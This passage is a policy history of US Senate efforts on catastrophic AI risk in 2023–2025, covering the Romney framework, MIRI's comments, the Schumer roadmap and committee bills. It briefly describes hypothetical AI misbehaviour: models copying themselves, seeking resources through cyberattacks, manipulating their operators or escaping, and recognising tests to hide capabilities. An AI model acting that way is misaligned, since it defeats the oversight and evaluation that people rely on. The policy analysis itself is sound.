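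Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation gave the testimony closest to what the senators later proposed. He warned of "progressively more general intelligence" and said AI could speed the spread of biological, cyber and nuclear weapons. He wanted the government to oversee the hardware, training and release of models. Independent experts would assess the most advanced models before training, at intervals during it and before release, and the government could hold back a model that failed.

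Romney replied that he understood about half of the recommendations, and that senators were not going to work out the safeguards themselves. He said that if he were running a company, he would put one person in charge and let that person hire the experts.

### The framework of April 2024

On 16 April 2024 Romney published a two-page framework with Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, a Maine independent. The framework addressed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They sent it with a letter to the four senators of the AI Working Group, who published their roadmap a month later.

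The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (AGORA, 2024) covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the number from Biden's order and expected officials to revise it regularly. Although the framework put biological threats first, it left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. The order could therefore have covered a specialized model for designing viruses that the framework did not.

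Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have had to report big customers to the oversight body and check who they were, especially if they were foreign. Developers would have had to notify the same body before starting to train a covered model. During development, they would have had to build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft or leaks.

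The developer would have needed a licence before release. The licensing evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four threats. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. These provisions filled two of the gaps in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which had given no standard for refusing a licence and had not mentioned open models.

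The senators offered four options for the oversight body:

- An interagency body, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The Energy Department, with its supercomputers, national laboratories and experience of classified information.
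- A new agency, because the risks did not fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

Whichever option Congress chose, the body would have employed AI scientists as well as weapons and security specialists, and would have reported to Congress on new and unforeseen risks. Leaving the choice open let four senators agree without first deciding which agency would gain power.

The accompanying letter, included in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), shows how loss of control dropped out of the discussion of catastrophic risk. The senators wrote that Biden's order had "echoed the concern over catastrophic risk" through its focus on CBRN and cyber risks, but they left out its clause on human control and its reference to self-copying. They acknowledged disinformation, fraud, bias and lost jobs, and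 said their framework would add to, not replace, proposals on other risks. They also wanted it to be a basis for international coordination, so the shared-threat framing survived.

### MIRI's objection and the case for a narrower scope

The senators asked for comments by 17 May. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose chief executive had predicted at the eighth forum that humans would go extinct, sent a five-page reply, *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI called the framework an "excellent first step" and praised the interest in international coordination. It mainly asked that developers also test for "model autonomy", meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself and not from a malicious user. Even a well-intentioned developer's model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy itself to another computer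 or manipulate the people running it.

MIRI's argument also affected when models should be tested. Terrorists need access to a model to misuse it, so testing before release may be enough to address misuse if the developer prevents theft. But a model that acts on its own could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. MIRI therefore wanted tests throughout development, along with security measures against both theft and escape by the model itself.

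MIRI also asked for outside audits and for a threshold that regulators could change quickly. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and would not need a licence.

The senators did not explain in their letter why they had left out loss of control, but there were good arguments for a narrower scope. Weapons threats are easier to test for. Specialists can list the steps in making a pathogen and measure how much further a non-expert gets with the model than without it. MIRI conceded that testing for autonomy is much harder, because testers have to find everything a model can do, and nobody yet knew how to be sure they had. The government also already had biologists, chemists and nuclear physicists who could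 judge the results. Companies and other senators are also more likely to accept a regulator with a short list of dangers, because the limits of its power are clear.

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown's CSET, had given another reason at the September hearing. He said that officials had limited attention, and that superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them. He advised the government to study and monitor the danger from such systems while it acted on more pressing ones, and thought how it handled immediate threats would shape its response to later ones.

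These arguments justify starting with weapons. They are less convincing reasons to leave out loss of control altogether, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which the framework would have regulated, had already promised in their own policies to test their models for autonomy. The senators could have required companies to run those tests and publish the results without making either a condition for a licence.

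The weapons threat was also more disputed than the framework suggests. Murdick told the same hearing that information on making dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott disagreed. He said that lack of knowledge had been the last barrier to biological weapons, since a pandemic, unlike a nuclear bomb, needs no rare material: "all of our cells are the factories". The senators had chosen a danger that experiments could measure, but RAND was still comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could plan a biological attack, and the size of the danger was not yet settled.

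### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney introduced the framework's successor, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), on 19 December 2024. Reed, Moran and King joined him again, along with Hassan, and the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added radiological weapons to the four threats.

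The sponsors chose the Commerce Department from the four options. Their bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would design an evaluation, which the sponsors called a take-home test because developers would run it on their own models and send in the results. The office would then have up to 90 days to review a model and could prohibit its release if the safeguards were insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and fines for breaking the law could reach $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

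The bill proposed a regulator with real penalties and settled much that Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had left open, but it weakened the licence. The framework required developers to get the government's approval before releasing a model. The bill only required them to test the model and notify the regulator, and they could then release it unless the regulator found a reason to object. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, described this as a "presumption of approval".

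| | Executive order, October 2023 | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | CBRN and cyber threats |
| Before training | Developer reports its plans | Developer notifies the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | No permission needed | Evaluation and licence | Developer tests and notifies; the office may prohibit release |
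| Tests for loss of control | Developer reports any it has run on self-copying | Outside the evaluation, which considers only the four threats | The office may not require them |
| Other countries | Promote AI safety with them, including competitors | A basis for international coordination, in the letter | Not mentioned |

The bill adopted almost none of what MIRI had asked for. Like the framework, it kept loss of control out of the evaluation. The office could not require developers to test for any risk beyond CBRN and cyber, according to AGORA's copy of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce would have made recommendations on the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but only Congress could have changed it. Developers would have run their own tests, although the office could have asked for more material. The bill defined deployment as giving others access to a model, so a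 model that a company used only internally would never have been reviewed. The office's studies of unforeseen risks, due every two years, could have covered loss of control, but they would have led only to reports.

Some supporters described the bill as broader than it was. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. The ban on other required tests makes that claim hard to defend, except where a model's misalignment shows up as skill at cyberattacks or weapons design.

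The language changed along with the scope. The April title included the aim to "mitigate AI-enabled extreme risks", while the December title referred to preserving American dominance and did not mention risk. In April, Romney said AI brought enormous risks to "national security and our humanity at large", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. He repeated the sentence almost word for word in December but ended it at "national security". The sponsors wanted American industry to "develop and maintain an advantage" over foreign adversaries in April, but by December the office's mission included ensuring that the industry "remains dominant" over them.

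The change was one of emphasis, because the rivalry framing had been there from the start. In *Opening Statement*, his prepared text for the September hearing, Romney (2023) warned that China was seeking "supremacy in technology". Moran had spoken in April of a competitive edge over adversaries, and the bill's "sense of Congress" clause still repeated the April wording about an advantage. The new title was probably aimed at the Republicans who had won the White House and the Senate in November, since Romney now offered the bill as a starting point for "the incoming administration" as well as for Congress. If so, the sponsors were using the rivalry framing to win support for a domestic safety measure, as Amodei had done in July 2023. But dropping international coordination also changed the substance of the proposal, because it removed the only part that treated AI as a danger countries might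 handle together.

The bill had no time to pass because that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after the bill's introduction. Romney also retired from the Senate. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after the day of introduction. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January, as CounselStack records.

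## The Senate roadmap of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions from the nine Insight Forums, a month after Romney and his three colleagues had sent it their framework on extreme risks. The group's members, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, called the document a roadmap and titled it "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence". It is 31 pages long, with 19 pages of text and a nine-page appendix that lists the guests and summarizes each forum. Like the licensing frameworks, it had no legal force. The senators wrote it for the Senate's committees, which would have to draft any bills.

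The four senators set out to identify "areas of consensus", which strongly influenced what the roadmap included. According to the appendix, every guest at the second forum, on innovation, agreed that the government should spend at least as much on AI research as the NSCAI had recommended in 2021. Several of those guests ran technology companies or invested in them. Guests at the eighth forum "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophic and existential risks, and mostly agreed only that more research and collaboration were necessary. Whatever the senators privately believed, a search for consensus in these discussions would have produced a spending target and very little to propose about extinction.

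### The request for 32 billion dollars

In the longest chapter, on supporting innovation, the AI Working Group called for at least 32 billion dollars a year for AI outside defence, the NSCAI's figure. The commission had proposed doubling funding each year, but the senators wanted to reach the full amount "as soon as possible". They proposed raising the ordinary yearly budget towards the target and filling the gap in the meantime with emergency appropriations, which are easier to secure because they generally don't count against Congress's annual spending limits.

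The roadmap then lists twelve priorities, including research across the science agencies, the parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had never fully funded, advanced chip design, shared computing for researchers, prize competitions, robotics, and better government computer systems. The senators did not assign a sum to any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, complained in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that they had taken the NSCAI's total and attached a "laundry list" to it without drawing up a budget. He thought most of the money could plausibly end up in semiconductors.

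The missing sums matter for safety because one of the twelve items was funding for AI work at NIST, including the US AI Safety Institute. Congress had given the institute 10 million dollars that year, so a thousandth of the 32 billion would have more than tripled its budget. But the same item also covered repairs to NIST's neglected buildings, and the roadmap did not specify how much would go to testing models. Another item would have paid for more staff and better software at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

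The senators listed defence spending separately, again with twelve priorities, and set no total. The first three deal with the weapons threats that Romney's group had written about a month earlier. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would get tools for evaluating models. Several departments would assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI makes worse. The third priority is to support further advances in using AI to synthesize chemicals and biological material, while also safeguarding against dangerous pathogens. Most of the other nine would help the military use AI, for example in weapons platforms, supply chains and purchasing.

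Schumer described the request more bluntly than the roadmap did. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he called it a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding to secure America's dominance in AI". The roadmap does not use the word "dominance". He said Young and Rounds had spoken eloquently about how far the United States would fall behind without the money. The dangers he mentioned were lost jobs, biased systems, invasions of privacy, damage to creative workers and the corruption of elections. He did not mention extinction or any other catastrophe to the Senate that day, though five months earlier he had asked a room of experts for their p(doom).

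### Funding research and considering rules

Four senators cannot spend money or regulate a company on their own, so they "encouraged" the committees to act on both, but what they encouraged differed between the two. Of the twelve items on the non-defence list, seven begin with "Funding", one with "Authorizing", and the other four with "Providing" or "Supporting".

The chapter called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" is less than two pages long and gives the committees six tasks:

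- Support work on methods of testing models, including audit standards and rewards for finding flaws.
- Investigate what follows from different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open.
- Develop a framework for deciding when the law should require tests before release.
- Explore whether companies and the government need a centre for sharing information about AI risks.
- Consider a risk regime based on what models can do.
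- Develop legislation to advance research on the risks.

Only the last of the six tasks calls for a bill, and that bill would support research. A committee could have carried out all six without requiring anything of developers. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the whole document as containing "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

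As with catastrophic risk, the roadmap asked committees only to "consider" and "review" many questions about copyright and transparency. But the senators could be firm about rules they agreed on. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and encouraged committees to develop legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The weaker verbs therefore probably reflect a lack of agreement more than a general dislike of regulation.

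### A risk regime based on capabilities

At the start of the safeguarding chapter, the AI Working Group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". This was voluntary, and the industry would presumably have written the standards. Mowshowitz asked whether companies would comply, whether the standards would be good enough to keep people alive, and what would happen if a model became dangerous before its release. He doubted that the senators were ready for the last question.

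The senators gave the committees a comparison of three ways to decide which systems the government should watch. The government could go by technical measures, such as training compute or parameter count; by use, as IBM had argued in May 2023; or by capabilities, which the senators preferred, as Altman had. Under a capability-based regime, testers would find out what a model can do, such as how much it helps a non-expert make a pathogen. Its developer's duties would depend on the result, regardless of the model's size or intended use.

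This avoids the trouble IBM's approach had with general-purpose models. But to turn the idea into law, a committee would have had to list the dangerous capabilities, settle on tests for them, choose the result at which duties begin and define those duties. The senators did none of this, and instead asked for a regime that covers short-, medium- and long-term risks, keeps up with research, protects companies' proprietary information and leaves room for innovation. Committees could explore "proxy metrics" for capabilities that tests could not yet measure, and computing power is the obvious candidate.

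A regime of this kind depends on the quality of its tests, and Mowshowitz thought overconfidence in them was the most likely way for it to go badly wrong. He listed reasons a test might miss an ability that a model has. The testers might not know how to ask for it, or a little further training might bring it out. The model might recognize the test and hide what it can do. It might do the damage during training, before anyone tests it for release. MIRI raised much the same concern about Romney's framework two days after the roadmap came out.

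Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more hopeful. She told Frazier (2024), for the Lawfare analysis *The Road to Regulating AI*, that she welcomed a focus on specific capabilities over proxies such as computing power, because it would not burden most work in AI and biotechnology. She had a good case for biology, since a single high threshold, like the one in Romney's framework, would miss small specialized models. But the senators had not ruled out proxies, and a regulator might have had little else to use until the tests improved.

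It is also unclear how far the senators had chosen to regulate AI by its capabilities rather than its uses. In another chapter they suggested "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", which is close to IBM's position. Mowshowitz read the roadmap as a decision to regulate by capability, but the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a set of proposals for carrying out the roadmap, treats regulation by use as its main approach. Both readings have some support in the text, since the senators put the two approaches in separate chapters and never explained which should govern a general-purpose model.

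### AGI as a national security question

The roadmap discusses AGI only in its chapter on national security. The AI Working Group asked committees to consider legislation to keep the intelligence agencies monitoring AI developed by adversaries, including AGI. The senators also acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose systems becoming AGI, and noted that people disagree on what AGI is. They asked the relevant committees to define it better, estimate how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and base a policy on that analysis.

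These were sensible questions, and Schumer had put some of them to the eighth forum. But taking them in the senators' order could have delayed action indefinitely, because researchers had argued about the definition of AGI for years. The Future of Life Institute objected that risk rises with capability rather than starting at a fixed line. It argued that current systems already behaved unpredictably and that Congress could regulate the most advanced ones without first agreeing on a definition.

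The roadmap's most drastic ideas come a few paragraphs later. The senators asked for a framework to determine "when, or if" the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. They also asked when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They suggested an approach like the Energy Department's rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment anyone creates it. A company that trained such a system could hardly sell it to the public. Mowshowitz, who had not expected the idea, wondered whether everyone at OpenAI and Google DeepMind might need a security clearance by 2027.

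Classification would restrict developers much more than a licence, which allows release. In securitization theory, it is the exceptional measure that was missing from the one-sentence statement on extinction. But the senators tied it to rivalry. They asked what an adversary could do with the system and did not ask what the system might do if its American developer lost control of it. A model powerful enough to be classified might well pose that second danger too, but classification would mainly keep it away from foreigners, while the developer could continue to build and run it in secret.

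The nuclear comparison is also a little surprising, because Schumer had asked guests at the eighth forum to avoid comparing AI with nuclear power or bioweapons and to find new analogies (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He said that AI was not as inherently dangerous as either in most of its applications.

The senators wrote that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons. They asked committees to consider two national commissions' recommendations, including ways to keep adversaries from getting what they would need for an AI-enhanced weapons programme. They also wanted agencies to have the authority to pursue agreements on AI with "our allies and international partners". They did not suggest talking to China about a danger common to both countries, so little remained of the framing of AI as a shared threat.

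### What the word counts show

The roadmap calls the eighth forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) and Omaar had both used a blunter title that included "Doomsday Scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, had already omitted that wording, describing a forum on the risks associated with AI and on mitigating them "to maximize the benefits".

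The roadmap dropped some of the substance along with the old heading. Schumer had closed the eighth forum by calling for enforceable guardrails and research on alignment. The guardrails in the roadmap's safeguarding chapter are voluntary. The chapter does not mention alignment, and the research it describes is on "the risks posed by various AI system capabilities".

The phrase "doomsday scenarios" still appears in the introduction, where the senators cited the threat of them as one reason they had formed the group, and once more in the appendix. The table gives hand counts of this and other terms in the main text (pages 2 to 20) and the appendix (pages 22 to 30). The counts treat a name followed directly by its abbreviation as one occurrence and exclude one guest's job title that contains "China".

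| Term | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 6 | 0 |
| China or the Chinese Communist Party | 5 | 1 |
| Adversary or adversaries | 4 | 2 |
| Competitiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Bias or biased | 1 | 2 |
| Doomsday | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 1 |
| Existential | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

The counts show that the senators avoided the language of catastrophe, but not that they replaced it with talk of China. Schumer had mentioned China more often in his short opening statement to the ninth forum than he and his colleagues did in the roadmap's 19 pages. The roadmap's five references to China concern driverless cars, social scoring, energy and digital trade, which comes up twice. The influence of rivalry with China is clearer in the NSCAI's spending target and in the proposals to classify or control powerful systems.

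Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risks "just once". That is correct for the term itself, which appears only in the appendix's summary of the eighth forum. But "doomsday scenarios" appears twice, and in the AGI passage the senators ask committees to estimate the magnitude of the risks. The count is also wrong if "associated material" includes the guests' written statements, which the appendix links to, because Bourgon devoted much of his to extinction. Still, the newspaper was right that the senators mostly sidestepped the subject, and they never referred in any words to people losing control of an AI system.

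### The reception

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of statements published the day after the release, described reactions from civil society groups as "almost uniformly negative". Most of these critics thought the senators had neglected discrimination, workers and the power of large companies, and were not worried about extinction. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, also counted words and found "bias" three times, twice in the appendix. By that measure, bias received scarcely more attention than catastrophic risk. People worried about present harms had often competed for the Senate's attention with those worried about future catastrophe, and the roadmap gave neither group binding rules.

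They even wanted some of the same rules. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, called for laws requiring companies to show their products were safe before release. Russell had asked for the same requirement at the eighth forum because he feared losing control of AI. Kak and Myers West also called the forums a "stalling tactic". The forums took up much of a year, but it is hard to know whether anyone intended the delay. Evan Greer, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said the roadmap read as though Sam Altman and technology lobbyists had written it. Her description fits the roadmap's spending better than its rules, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency and the senators did not propose one.

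Businesses were much happier. Arvind Krishna of IBM, who had opposed licences at the first forum, commended the report and offered to help carry it out. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased to find no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal agency. Paul Lekas, of the Software & Information Industry Association, praised the 32 billion dollars. Omaar thought Europe had made a mistake by regulating first and that Congress was learning from it.

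Free-market writers liked the roadmap's lack of new rules but disliked its proposed spending. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* cited a forecast that private spending on AI could reach 200 billion dollars by 2025, and welcomed the fact that the roadmap imposed no constraints like those in the European Union's AI Act. Matt Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, objected that several provisions dealt with "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", and named the export controls on AI and the rules modelled on those for nuclear secrets. Roll Call, by contrast, reported that the senators had downplayed catastrophic risk.

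Mowshowitz agreed with Mittelsteadt about the document's contents but drew the opposite conclusion. He regretted that the senators had avoided plain language, and thought they were split on whether to take existential risk seriously. But he saw most of the important safety proposals in the text, presented as ordinary policy: testing before release, proxies where tests fail, export controls, security mechanisms built into chips, and an inquiry into AGI. He found it "hard not to consider this a win". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, a guest at the second forum, who had cited the roadmap as evidence that the AI safety movement was dead or fading.

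Cowen exaggerated in calling the movement dead, since it had got classification onto a list of official proposals. But Mowshowitz was probably too generous, because the senators had asked for further thought about almost every safety measure he listed and gave the committees no deadline for any of them.

Members of Congress already working on catastrophic risk carried on. Romney told Roll Call that nobody in the United States had yet restricted actions that could lead to existential or other serious consequences, and that he would like to see such restrictions. Ted Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction, said he and his colleagues were still gathering data on whether AI might help someone build a better chemical or biological weapon. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had worked on one narrow safeguard, a provision in the House committee's version of the yearly defence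 bill that would require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

### The Future of Life Institute's version

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, made the most thorough attempt to build on the roadmap. On 17 June 2024 it released recommendations for carrying out the senators' ideas. It praised the senators' understanding of the issues but worried that leaving so much to the committees could delay legislation "until it is too late", particularly with an election in November.

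For advanced general-purpose systems, the institute proposed turning the "capabilities-based risk regime" into a licensing system. Developers would have to prove before release that a system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Independent auditors, employed or accredited by the government, could prohibit the release if they found a serious unresolved risk. The rules would cover any model that exceeded one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ operations in training, 100 billion parameters, two trillion tokens (small pieces of text) of training data, or a certain score on a test of capabilities or risk. Using several thresholds makes it less likely that a dangerous model will escape the rules because one measure is out of date. The institute estimated that fewer than ten existing systems would exceed its computing threshold, which was a tenth of the one in Biden's order.

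A new agency would enforce the rules. It could begin inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later, as the government's cybersecurity agency had done within the Department of Homeland Security. Developers of the most advanced systems would face strict liability, so they would pay for the harm their systems caused even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute argued that reasonable care cannot remove all the risks of such systems because nobody can anticipate them all.

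These proposals filled most of the gaps the senators had left, which shows that a more specific document was possible. But the senators needed two Republicans and two Democrats to agree, and the institute did not. The institute's requirement of net public benefit would have been especially hard to agree on, because a developer can test whether a model helps with pathogens but can hardly prove in advance that society will be better off with it.

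### Whether a roadmap could have done more

Schumer answered his critics by saying they had misunderstood the roadmap's purpose. He had meant it to inform the committees and empower them to write legislation, Frazier reported, not to produce legislation directly. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he told the Senate. KUOW's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* reported that he had also ruled out a single large AI bill, so that subjects that were ready would not have to wait for the rest. After the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved a group of AI bills, he called many of them "exactly what I had in mind" in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*.

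This defence has considerable merit. Committee chairs guard their jurisdiction, as Rounds had acknowledged in December, and a finished bill from four outsiders might have stalled. The four also had to agree among themselves, and any of them could have refused to sign a document that called for licences.

The defence explains why the roadmap contains no legal text, but not why the senators were more specific on some subjects than on others. They cited six Senate bills by number, four in the chapter on innovation and none in the chapter on safeguarding. They did not mention Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, or the one that Romney, Reed, Moran and King had addressed to them a month before. Neither framework had become a bill by then, so neither had a number, but the senators endorsed a federal privacy law without citing a bill number. They could also have endorsed mandatory tests for the largest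 models in a single sentence and left the details to a committee.

Even then, it would have been unclear which committee was responsible. In the introduction, the AI Working Group justified its existence by pointing out that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The Future of Life Institute noted that this is especially true of general-purpose systems, which hospitals, banks and armies may all use at once. Yet the senators left the risk regime and the study of AGI to "the relevant committees" without naming any. On the day the roadmap was released, by contrast, Klobuchar's Rules Committee was already voting on three bills about AI in elections.

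Schumer hoped to pass AI legislation by the end of the year. When Roll Call asked Romney whether his proposal might be part of it, he said it was unlikely "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

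## How the 2024 bills failed and Washington's priorities changed, May 2024 to July 2025

The AI Working Group's roadmap left legislation to the Senate's committees, and the bills on testing and research went mainly to the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell chaired it, and Ted Cruz of Texas was its senior Republican. Its most important bills for advanced AI were the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law, and the CREATE AI Act, which would have done the same for a shared computing service for researchers. The committee approved both in July 2024, but neither got a vote on the Senate floor.

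### A voluntary institute and a shared computer

Cantwell and Todd Young introduced their bill on the institute in April 2024, and those who joined them included Schumer, Rounds and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. The original version of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) gave the institute three tasks: helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, helping the government use AI, and writing guidelines that promoted technical standards and innovation. The institute would judge the effects of AI systems from public information and whatever companies volunteered. A developer could have refused to let officials test whether its model could help with pathogens.

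The bill therefore gave the institute none of the power over releases that Romney and his colleagues proposed for their own office that December. It also kept little of the framing of AI as a shared threat. The version the committee approved directed officials to form coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments", and excluded China from them until the US Trade Representative found that China was honouring its World Trade Organization commitments.

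Even so, the bill would have turned some of the attention of 2023 into an institution that no president could abolish without Congress. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it in the week of the committee vote, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. They gave up little by supporting the bill, since it required nothing of them.

The House version of the CREATE AI Act would have authorized 430 million dollars a year for the National AI Research Resource for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, or nearly 2.6 billion in total. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, noted that Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The National Science Foundation had been running the resource as a pilot since January 2024. It offered researchers free or cheap access to data and computing power, which Amodei had asked senators to fund in July 2023.

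The committee pulled both bills from a May meeting, and Axios (2024) reported that Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the next one. On 31 July the committee approved ten AI bills, all described in DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The institute bill passed by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The table also includes four other measures, one of them from the House.

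| Measure | Purpose | Last vote it had won by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put the AI Safety Institute into law | Senate committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | The House's version, with a new name for the institute | House committee |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing and data | Committees in both chambers |
| VET AI Act | Write guidelines for certifying outside evaluators of AI systems | Senate committee |
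| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Make the highest-impact uses of AI more transparent and accountable | Senate committee |
| Take It Down Act | Make it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent | Both chambers; law in May 2025 |

A bill by Cruz and Klobuchar did pass. Kraus (2026) wrote in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that Cruz "shepherded the only major AI bill that Congress has passed since ChatGPT's release". The bill dealt with a harm that had already happened to identifiable people, many of them young, and senators could vote for it without agreeing on anything about the future of AI.

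### Cruz's objections

In his prepared remarks at the start of the July meeting (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*), Cruz described regulatory capture. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that shields them from competition. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical". He said broad regulation would drive innovation to China, so AI laws should be "incremental and targeted".

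Regulatory capture, which Marcus and Hawley had raised in 2023, is a serious objection to licences. It applies poorly to a voluntary institute, which could not have stopped a small company from releasing anything. Cruz was right that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, but that would also be true just before the first one. Some companies had talked up the danger, but so had academics such as Bengio and Russell.

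Communications Daily reported in *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) that the committee voted 14 to 12 along party lines to block an amendment by Cruz that would have rescinded Biden's executive order. According to Axios, only Cruz supported an amendment that would have replaced the whole institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on the order and anything like it. If these were separate amendments, the other Republicans wanted to rescind the order but not to scrap the bill. The committee did adopt several of Cruz's amendments, including one against federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way", but he still went on to oppose the bill.

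His party was not united behind him. John Thune of South Dakota, whom Senate Republicans chose as their leader that November, had joined Klobuchar in writing the accountability bill in the table. After the committee approved it, he called for "basic rules of the road" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). But the party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", as MeriTalk reported. Cruz treated the institute as part of that order, so a vote for the institute looked like support for Biden's policy.

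Schumer was still optimistic. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he counted at least five AI bills that had advanced in two weeks. An objection on the Senate floor blocked two of them, Klobuchar's bills on deepfakes in political advertising, on the same day as the committee vote.

### What became of the 32 billion dollars

On 11 September the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote, including its own versions of the two main Senate bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill on the institute, which he proposed to call the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill would have authorized 10 million dollars for fiscal year 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *House Science Committee Passes Nine Bills* (2024), whereas the roadmap's target for AI spending outside defence was 32 billion dollars.

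FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills* reports that Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, argued that other countries were spending millions more on their safety institutes. She offered an amendment to remove the 10 million dollar figure so that Congress could provide more. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, replied that the sum was "more than enough" and double what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year. Stevens withdrew the amendment. The institute had also received a one-time 10 million dollars from a government technology fund in July, but Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 per cent.

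The $32 billion was supposed to come first from emergency appropriations. In September, the Computing Research Association reported rumours of such a bill but thought it unlikely before the election results were known. After the election, an analyst quoted in Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) said the target would be a "tough sell" to Republicans who wanted to cut spending. Congress never passed the emergency bill. It kept the government running on stopgap laws until March 2025, when it funded agencies for the rest of the fiscal year at roughly the previous year's levels.

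Agencies continued to fund AI research from their ordinary budgets, but Congress provided none of the increase the senators had requested in their roadmap. The closest it came was a provision in the July 2025 budget law that gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models trained on scientific data, less than 0.5 percent of the yearly target. The spending target had broad support but fared little better than the safety proposals.

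### Former laboratory staff before the Senate

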